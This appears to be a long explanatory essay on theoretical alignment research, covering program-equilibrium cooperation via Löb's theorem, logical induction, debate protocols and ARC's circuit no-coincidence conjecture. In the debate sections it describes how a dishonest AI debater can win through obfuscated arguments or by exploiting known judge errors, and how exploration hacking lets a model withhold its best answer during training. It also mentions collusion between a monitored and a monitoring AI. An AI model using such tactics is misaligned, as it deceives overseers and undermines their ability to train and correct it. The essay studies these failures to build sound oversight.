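The prediction changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only when its opponent's code is identical to its own will cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but changing even a comment in one copy makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which doesn't depend on how its opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too.

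It is much less clear what two FairBots do to each other. Each can cooperate only after proving that the other will, so it looks as though both will search in vain and defect. Critch put a version of the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that the two programs cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA can verify each of these lines:

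1. □A → B and □B → A. This is just the definition of FairBot.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two implications.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.

Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so PA proves "A and B", which means that both programs cooperate. Each program therefore finds the proof it was searching for.

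In the dam example, proving that an action is safe does nothing to make it safe, so the agent had no independent way to establish that provable safety implies safety. For FairBot, the corresponding implication is true by construction, because the program cooperates when it finds the proof. The argument also holds when the two programs aren't copies. They can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues note that they can even use different proof systems, if these have enough in common.

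Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that, unlike FairBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

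FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which is a weakness because it could defect and collect an extra point. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot has to search for this second proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The obstacle to self-trust applies here too, because proving that FairBot defects against such a program requires showing that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails, and PA can't rule out that a search through its proofs will find a proof of something false.

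### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search may never end, so no computer can run it as described. Critch studied a version, FairBot_k, that considers only proofs of at most k characters. This needed a new form of Löb's theorem, because each step of the old proof produces longer proofs, which might not fit in the limit. Write □_k φ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and S for a proof system that contains PA. Critch's theorem is that if

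S ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

and f grows fast enough, then there is a threshold k̂ such that S ⊢ p(k) for all k above k̂. For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) means "they cooperate" and f(k) is simply k. So they cooperate once k is large enough. Critch published the result in a logic journal in 2019.

In July 2026 Levine was using AI systems to collect open problems for mathematicians. Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted about 200 pages of problems in one night, and Levine asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each was open, well posed and relevant to safety. While checking a problem about bounded versions of Löb's theorem, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected his theorem's hypothesis on July 28.

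The trouble seems to lie in the condition on f, since Levine's final version of the problem mentions "the internal domination" that the theorem requires. The 2016 text requires only that f grow fast, but the proof uses that growth inside S, so S has to be able to *prove* it. For example, let p(k) be the statement that no number up to k encodes a contradiction in S, and define f(k) as k if p(k) is true and as 0 if it is false. If S is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so it grows fast enough. S can also prove the hypothesis of the theorem, because either p(k) is true, or f(k) is 0 and there is nothing to check, since no proof has zero characters. The theorem would then imply that S can prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. FairBot_k avoids this because its f is defined as k.

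*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* has since given a Lean-checked proof of a version of the theorem for a specially designed proof system. In November, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) did the same for a concrete extension of PA in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Critch had assumed that S can check a proof of length n with another proof whose length is proportional to n. Their paper replaces this assumption with a theorem that the checking proof's length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n. That theorem took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote.

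The Löbian argument also exposed an error in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The paper describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and gives an example in which it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once k is large. If the program found a proof of the quoted statement, it would defect, and the statement would then be true because its first half is false. Intuition had misled specialists in the subject, which is a good reason to have a machine check such results.

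How large k has to be is still an open question. Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists but don't compute it. Levine's problem, listed as MAIS-01 in a public collection, is to find how much Löb's theorem can lengthen a proof. Suppose S has a proof of □P → P that uses at most k symbols. How many symbols does the shortest proof of P need, in the worst case, as a function of k and the length of P? Levine would like a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system, and then a number k̂ above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. As a first step, Levine suggests running the search in a weak system for two particular agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

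The constants matter because an overhead of (log₂ k)¹⁶, for example, stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³², and no computer could search all proofs of that length. The true threshold may be far lower, since degree 16 is only an upper bound. MAIS-01 is well posed once someone fixes the proof system and the coding, and an AI system may well solve it soon. An explicit threshold would show whether this kind of cooperation could happen between programs on real hardware. The result would have little bearing on language models, since nobody knows how to prove useful facts about what a large neural network will do. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that gap. They care about the subject because cooperation between AI systems can also mean collusion, for instance when developers use one system to monitor another.

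Duclaux and colleagues worked out 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how short a proof S has that a search of length k finds nothing. That in turn depends on how short a proof can be that S contains no contradiction of length k, which is an old open problem in logic. So a program of this kind can often prove that another program will find a proof, but a proof that the other will fail may be too long for it to find.

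### Prices for unproved statements

Proof is also a demanding standard of trust. An agent that hasn't found a proof may still have good reason to think a statement likely or unlikely, just as people would give a one in ten chance that some distant digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this, because it gives every provable statement probability 1, even if no one has found a proof. The problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them is called logical uncertainty.

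Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, answered it with an imaginary stock market. For every sentence φ there is a share that is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. On day n, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each share, and this price serves as its probability for φ. Meanwhile a slow process, such as a program that lists the theorems of PA one by one, reveals which statements are provable. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices, and it is efficient if a computer can work out its orders for day n in a time polynomial in n. The definition is then a single sentence:

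*A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.*

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Some sentences are never proved or disproved, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the market keeps pricing statements like "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.5. A trader who sells these shares makes about 0.4 on each, on average, and can limit the risk by waiting for old bets to settle before placing new ones. A logical inductor must therefore eventually stop making this mistake.

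Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of listing theorems. Their algorithm considers more traders each day, caps their losses, and searches for prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit. They also derived many properties from the definition. In the limit the prices behave like coherent probabilities, so the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 1. A logical inductor learns any pattern among provable statements that an efficient program can generate, often long before the proofs arrive. It also comes to trust itself in the sense that, roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 80%, is at least about 80%. And as n grows, its probability that PA has no contradiction of up to n symbols approaches 1, as it does for any other computable function of n.

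The guarantees concern only what happens eventually, and none gives a date by which the prices will be good. A logical inductor would still satisfy the definition if someone replaced its prices for the first trillion days with random numbers, because a trader can gain only a finite amount in a finite number of days. The algorithm itself also relies on a brute-force search that is far too slow to use in practice.

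### What a good definition changed

Logical induction resembles the definition of secure encryption. People had been listing properties that good reasoning under logical uncertainty should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with one requirement about what an efficient adversary can't do. Many of the listed properties followed from it as theorems, which is the kind of evidence Wentworth looks for in a definition. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), more modestly calls it a "partial solution".

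Goldwasser and Micali, however, also had an encryption method that people could run. Logical induction hasn't given developers a comparable tool or required any of them to train or deploy a model differently, so by that standard it wasn't decisive. Its effect has been on theory. It showed that a vague question about good reasoning can have a precise answer that many people accept, and it gave researchers a model of an agent that is uncertain about mathematics and about its own future beliefs.

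The Löbian obstacle seems to come from demanding certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong hadn't shown that such agents do approve of successors like themselves. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of a decision theory in which an agent sticks to the policy that looked best before its observations came in. So twelve years after the obstacle was described, there is some positive theory of trust between an agent and its successors, but it is still about idealised agents.

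In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), Critch set out the next problem, which is to find a procedure for managing uncertainty well on a fixed machine, say one with a gigabyte of memory and a one-gigahertz processor. Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities, describes good reasoning with unlimited computing power. Logical induction describes a reasoner that computes for a limited time each day but may take arbitrarily long to become good. Neither provides such a procedure. Critch rules out using a much larger computer to find the best program for the small machine, because the whole procedure has to fit on the small machine. The procedure must also be simple enough to prove theorems about, so that researchers can know how a very capable system will behave before anyone builds it.

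This request is much less exact than MAIS-01. "Managing uncertainty well" has no agreed definition on fixed hardware, where nobody can appeal to what happens in the limit, so most of the task is finding one. Language models make the need for a definition clearer, because they handle uncertainty about mathematics on fixed hardware, often very well, but nobody can yet prove comparable guarantees about their reasoning, so they fail Critch's other condition.

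## Whether a weak judge can get the truth from two stronger debaters

Nobody can yet prove that a language model reasons well. People don't need such a proof when they can check the model's answers, but for some tasks they can't. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of an AI system writing a long report on public policy. Its developers want to reward good reports during training, but they may not understand the subject well enough to tell which ones are good. If they reward whatever looks right to them, they teach the system to write reports that look right, whether or not they are. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. The informal question is whether people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

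In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed getting help from a second AI system. Two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. Training rewards each debater only for winning. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and whether that is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

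In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has heard only one line of argument, but if each debater always makes its best move, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, a novice who can't judge a move in the board game Go can learn something about it by watching two experts play on from there and seeing who wins.

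### A judge who checks one step

To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and asked which yes-or-no questions a debate would answer correctly if both sides played perfectly.

With no debate, H has to answer the question q alone. If Alice can make one statement x, H can also handle questions where the answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. If Bob can reply with a statement y, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply:

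there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Complexity theorists already knew that polynomially many of these alternations are enough to express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the question, with no limit on time. So for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting exactly how many primes are below a number hundreds of digits long.

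A long computation shows how so weak a judge can manage this. Suppose a program starts with a 100-digit number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by some fixed number, and repeats this 1,048,576 times. The judge has time to check only one squaring. Alice announces the final result and Bob says it is wrong. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice states the number the program had reached halfway, after 524,288 steps.
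2. Bob says which half contains a mistake.
3. Alice states the number in the middle of that half, Bob again picks a side, and so on.
4. After 20 halvings a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

If Alice's final result is false, one half of the computation starts from a correct number and ends with a false one. This is the first half if her midpoint is false and the second half if her midpoint is correct. If Bob knows the correct numbers, he can choose that half each round until a single false step remains. If Alice is honest, every step is correct and Bob loses whichever halves he chooses. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round. The judge must be able to read the state of the computation at a given moment, which is why the theorem limits memory and not time.

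*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read by counting the judge's queries to the transcript, because human time is one of the scarcest resources in any real use of debate. For a question of length n, the judge needs only O(log n) queries, if a debate can settle the question at all. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so making a question much longer adds few queries. The problems that debates can settle with this few queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each length of question. The result limits how much the judge has to read, but it doesn't establish whether a person would understand it.

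Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and don't expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. Their point was that the judge's weakness need not limit what AI systems can learn to do under supervision.

### Limiting the honest side's work

In the squaring example, Bob can run the program himself. If it had 2³⁰⁰ steps, no machine could run it, and an honest Bob couldn't work out the midpoint. The 2018 theorem guarantees that the honest side has a winning strategy, but not that any real system could compute it. A liar might therefore win because the honest side can't do the computation needed to defend the truth.

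*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this by limiting the running time of both the judge and the debater arguing for the correct answer. In a debate that meets the paper's definition, that debater has the higher expected payoff even when it keeps to its limit and its opponent has no limit. A developer would want this because a dishonest system can't win merely by using more computation.

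But the newer guarantee requires debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. In the squaring example, Alice would write down all 1,048,576 intermediate numbers at the start, and Bob would point to the first false one. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), an AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. The original game avoids this work because the debaters go into detail only where they disagree. The newer guarantee also covers fewer problems, because for many questions in PSPACE the full argument would be far too long to write down.

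### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Keeping the original game doesn't work, because we can't assume that honest debaters will usually have the resources to win it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces, so that both sides know that one piece is false but neither can tell which. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

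For example, a computer can often show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 10,403 were prime, dividing 2 to the power 10,402 by 10,403 would leave remainder 1. It leaves 9,296, so 10,403 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 101 and 103. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly on numbers of any practical size. But nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two random 500-digit primes, and the encryption methods described earlier depend on that.

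Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows she is lying, but he has to pick one range to challenge. If he picks a range without a factor, everything Alice says from then on is true and she wins. To find the factor by guessing, he would need about 500 lucky choices in a row, each with a one in ten chance. Bob was safe in the squaring example because he could compute the midpoint, but here it is much harder to tell whether a range contains a factor than whether the number is prime.

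Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose in Barnes's experiments without anyone designing them. This negative finding seems to be the most decisive one about debate so far. It gave researchers a specific reason not to train systems with the original recursive game, and it showed that any replacement would have to work even when debaters make such arguments.

### Asking for probabilities

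The replacement that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose is *prover-estimator debate*. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a question into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for their answers. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and bets that it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked, and a human judge settles the claim at the bottom. In each round Alice's reward is proportional to

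a × (z − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability, z is 1 or 0 according to the new answer, and a is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 if she accepted his estimate. Before the final round, the protocol draws z at random using Bob's newer probabilities, so Alice earns money by catching him in an inconsistency. In the final round z comes from the judge. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

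In the prime number case, suppose there are four ranges and exactly one contains the smaller factor. Bob says each range is equally likely to contain it. He therefore gives 75% to each of Alice's four claims that a range contains no factor, but 0% to all four being true, since he thinks the number isn't prime. Alice picks a range and bets that 75% is too low. If the judge can check that range, she gains 0.25 three times in four, when it has no factor, and loses 0.75 one time in four, when it has one, so on average she gains nothing. She can profit only if she can locate the factor better than by chance, and in an obfuscated argument she can't.

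Alice also receives a reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. Since Bob's estimate gives "prime" zero probability, she would have done better by admitting that the number isn't prime.

Bob could abuse this method against an honest Alice. Suppose her argument has twelve parts, all true and all needed for the conclusion. Bob says exactly one part is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. He is wrong by only 1/12 about each part but completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by requiring *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρε whenever each part's probability of being wrong is at most ε.

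In this argument ρ is 12, the worst possible value for twelve parts. If the claim is instead that most of twelve studies support a drug, and eight of them do, two of the eight would have to be wrong to change the verdict. If someone picks those two at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the verdict is certain to change, so ρ is 4. Stable arguments rest on evidence with some redundancy. Mathematical proofs usually have none, because one false step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for the rest. This has become much more practical now that AI systems write very long Lean proofs.

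The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of levels in the argument. In the first half, Alice knows the answer to every smaller claim, and her argument is stable, on nearly all questions. Honest play then earns her at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on average on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. The second half covers every strategy Alice might use, honest or not. For each one there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

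Pr[Alice's answer is right] / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. So an Alice who answers correctly 60% of the time gets little more than 60% of what an honest Alice is sure of. The second half doesn't need stability. If the only arguments available are unstable, Alice's reward stays low even when she is right, and the developers lose a useful answer but don't reward a false one.

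An honest Alice can't use the argument from ranges even when the number is prime, because the judge couldn't tell it from the obfuscated version. But she needs only one stable argument. She could cite many independent runs of the Miller–Rabin test, since a few wrong results wouldn't change the conclusion.

### What the theorem costs

Stability also affects how long training takes. With twelve parts at each of five levels, if Bob challenged parts at random in the original game, he would find a single flaw about once in 12⁵, or 248,832, debates. With ρ equal to 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, debates.

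Bob needs more computing power than Alice, though. The theorem allows him a circuit whose size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of parts at each level and n the length of the question. At each point in the circuit he may also consult Alice's own strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant, and then Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's in the sense that complexity theorists care about. With q = 12, however, the first two factors alone multiply to more than 800 billion. With three parts, any two of which would be enough, they come to 1,536, and ρ is only 1.5. The theorem thus favours arguments that have a few strong, overlapping pieces of evidence at each level. It is possible that a better proof would lower the cost for the others, since nobody has shown that Bob needs a circuit this large.

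The proof also gives no practical way to construct Bob, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. It shows that a good Bob of limited size exists by building him through a series of corrections, but each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain.

Irving has explained why the theorem needs its requirement that Alice know the answers to her smaller claims. A standard method rewrites a computation in terms of polynomials so that any error shows up in many places at once. This provides plenty of independent evidence, and therefore stability, for almost anything. But Alice would then have to answer questions about those polynomials, and she may not know how. Without the requirement, the theorem would seem to cover far more than it could in practice.

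The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each part given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each part taken separately. Specialists had also circulated Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem with a central condition that needed repair. Such errors are easy to miss because the wrong definition expresses the same intuition as the right one.

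### What the theorems assume about people

All these theorems represent the human judge as an *oracle*, a source of answers that an algorithm can consult. In prover-estimator debate, the correct answer to a question is defined as whatever follows from the oracle's answers. If people consistently make the same mistake, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees the conclusion that follows from that mistake. The bridge assumption is that people judge narrow, concrete questions correctly.

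A judge who is right nearly all the time may not be good enough, because the debaters choose what the judge sees. Suppose the judge in the squaring example would accept a particular wrong result at about 1,000 of the 1,048,576 steps and is right about all the others, an accuracy of 99.9%. If a dishonest Alice knows where the judge fails, she can compute correctly up to one of those steps, insert the wrong result, and compute correctly from there. An honest Bob has to lead the judge to the only false step in her account, and the judge accepts it, so Alice wins every time.

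Asking more judges would help if their mistakes were independent, but The Alignment Project, which funds this kind of research, warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges. It lists protecting debate against systematic human error as an open problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave that problem to future work.

Some experiments suggest that a weak judge gains from having two opponents argue. Irving and colleagues tested this in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the debaters saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the debaters couldn't invent pixels, and the judge had no human biases. Later experiments used language models as debaters and judges, with some encouraging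 results on standard sets of questions. Irving thinks that experiments since the original paper have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so they provide little evidence about how common such arguments would be.

### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A theorem about optimal play is useful only if training leads to something close to optimal play. The 2018 theorem doesn't address whether it does. Prover-estimator debate has a stronger result about *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which Alice commits to the strategy that does best when Bob responds as well as he can. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that her knowledge and the stability of her argument each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.

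Those conditions are demanding. To guarantee that Alice is right 95% of the time, ε has to be 1%. With five levels, each condition can then fail on at most one question in 409,600 if ρ = 4, or about one in 1,100 if ρ = 1.5. The guarantee is also an average over a distribution of questions, and developers don't know in advance what distribution a deployed system will face.

Nobody has proved that the methods developers use to train neural networks reach such an equilibrium. A capable debater might even prevent it on purpose by never giving its best answer during training, so that training can't reinforce that answer. This tactic is known as exploration hacking. The theorem does let developers use Alice's average reward as a practical check. A low reward is a sign that training has failed or that her arguments don't meet the conditions. A high reward is reassuring only if Bob is as strong as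 the theorem requires, because Alice can also earn one by beating a weak Bob.

### Yudkowsky, Irving and the worth of such theorems

In August 2026 Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped to describe the Löbian obstacle, debated these matters for 90 minutes at a conference called ILIAD III. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject, each holding a hand at a height that showed how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about how hard alignment is. He thought "superalignment", meaning the alignment of systems far more capable than people, was more or less out of reach for current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed scalable oversight in depth and how Irving's new organisation, Resolution, might make a difference.

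A better theorem about debate couldn't settle that disagreement by itself, because Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can carry out. An institution could have a correct theorem and still train its systems in a way that violates the theorem's assumptions. Settling the disagreement would take evidence that some organisation can satisfy those assumptions in practice, or convincing evidence that none can. The theorem is more useful to someone who thinks the remaining gaps are ordinary research problems than to someone who expects institutions to fail at them.

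Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that brings together researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution wants more confidence that a superintelligent system will be aligned before anyone trains it. Its founders think the mainly experimental work at AI companies is unlikely to provide that confidence. They hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, much of it to pay for AI systems that do research. They chose theory partly because it gives them a way to filter those systems' output, and they consider a proof worth "a thousand experiments".

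Resolution looks for *asymptotic guarantees* rather than proofs that neural networks are safe. These are theorems showing that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely if training time, data and similar quantities are large enough. The theorems would rest on assumptions about training, and experimenters would try to make real training match them as closely as possible. Logical induction already showed the limits of such a guarantee, because "large enough" may be more than anyone can provide. The founders accept that their assumptions may not strictly hold, and that experiments could add confidence even to a formal proof. They also write that debate would be useless if its safe equilibria exist but practical training can't reach them. All their bets could fail, and one reason they give for staying independent of the AI companies is that, if they find only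 obstacles, they can publicize that more forcefully from outside.

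## Whether every surprising property of a circuit has a short explanation

The judge in a debate sees only what the debaters say, but a developer also has the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and could in principle use them to work out why a model behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants algorithms to do this, even if no person could follow the result. Its plan assumes that whatever a network does surprisingly well has an explanation somewhere in its structure. Researchers disagree about this assumption and couldn't settle it while it was vague, so in 2023 ARC turned it into a conjecture about circuits. ARC published the conjecture in February 2025, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, hoping that theoretical computer scientists would work on it.

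### Coincidences that have reasons

Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but mathematicians believe it. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, suggests that such beliefs are about whether a reason is likely to exist. He proposes a "no-miracle" principle that a surprising mathematical statement is true only if it is true for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of π's decimals, there ought to be an explanation for the excess that a mathematician could give.

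The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good informal explanation for this, but the proof ARC mentions assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements. This restriction matters because anyone who searches through enough contrived statements will find some that are surprising and true by luck. ARC wanted a criterion that doesn't depend on mathematical taste, so it counts the possible statements. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to describe and each have a 1% chance of being true. There are 1,024 of them, so about 10 should be true by luck. ARC's principle covers only coincidences too unlikely for luck to explain,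 given the number of statements.

### The conjecture

A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. It is *reversible* if every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so that the circuit's input can be recovered from its output. ARC considers reversible circuits with 3n wires. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

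Take n = 10, which means 30 wires. The first 20 bits of the input are free, so 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles 30-bit strings as though at random, each of these has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have property P all the same. If every wire passes through a gate that flips its bit, an input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in ten ones. That circuit's reason is easy to state. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, and that a fast algorithm can check it. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice s, such that:

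1. If C has property P, V accepts C with some s whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts with no s at all.

ARC suggests drawing a random circuit with n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and computes one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

V is more lenient than a proof checker, because it may accept circuits that lack property P as long as they are rare among random ones. It probably needs this leniency. Suppose a circuit leaves its first 10 wires unchanged and scrambles the other 20. Only 1,024 cases matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so about 37% of such circuits will have property P by luck. V must accept all of those, and the best reason for accepting them may be just that the first 10 wires are unchanged.

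At n = 10, luck would also produce many examples. The chance that a random circuit has no hit is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, but there are more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ ways to choose its gates. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows. At n = 20, the chance of no hit is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose the gates, so luck should produce no examples. Hilton says ARC chose P to be this improbable on purpose.

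### The statements ARC rejected

ARC began with triangles in random graphs. If a graph has three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair from different groups is joined with probability 1/100, it should contain about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. The discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the corresponding conjecture, in which the verifier has time to read the graph but not to count its triangles. The conjecture turned out to be true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons, and ARC concluded that graphs were too simple for it to learn much about explanation from them.

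ARC then tried ordinary circuits with a single output, using "the output is always 1" as the coincidence. This failed because many random circuits compute a constant, so the property isn't surprising, and because V could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs. If the circuit instead has 2n inputs and n outputs, and the property is that the outputs are never all zero, testing no longer works because violations are too rare to find by sampling. But random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions, while random reversible circuits seem to, at least if they are deep enough.

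Even the choice of gates can make the conjecture trivial. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips a bit only if two others are both 1. As a commenter pointed out, a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps all zeros to all zeros. No such circuit has property P, so the conjecture would be trivially true, with a V that rejects everything. ARC's gates avoid this, but its researchers accept that some other trick might trivialise their version, in which case they would revise it.

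### Why 99% and not 100%

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is a coNP problem, because a single counterexample input is a short proof that the circuit doesn't have P.

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any circuit D with n inputs and one output, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks x, y and z, leaves them unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z all zeros then keeps those zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote reverses this last condition, which doesn't affect the argument.) If V had to be right about 100% of circuits, the conjecture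 would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists reject.

The 99% threshold makes V's task much easier, since V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that could produce property P. It could begin by counting the gates of each type and flagging any circuit with unusual proportions. Very few random circuits would be flagged, just as very few long strings of coin tosses are 51% heads.

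Readers asked what the 99% refers to. Circuits with property P must always have good advice, so the second condition makes more sense if it means 99% of random circuits without P. Hilton agreed that this reading is more natural. The two readings are equivalent if almost no random circuits have P, and if many did, ARC would have to give up the conjecture anyway. Another reader found 99% arbitrary. ARC suspects that any fraction below 100% would work, if V's running time or the length of the advice can grow with the fraction.

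Glauber De Bona showed how to do this in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). A false alarm is a circuit that V accepts although it lacks P. The advice that makes V accept the circuit, together with an input that violates P, is a short proof that the circuit is a false alarm, so recognising false alarms is an NP problem. Recognising circuits without P is as hard as any problem in NP, so there is a fast translation that turns every false alarm into a circuit without P and every other circuit into one with P. De Bona's new verifier accepts a circuit only if V accepts both the circuit and its translation. Circuits with P still pass, but a false alarm passes only if V also wrongly accepts its translation.

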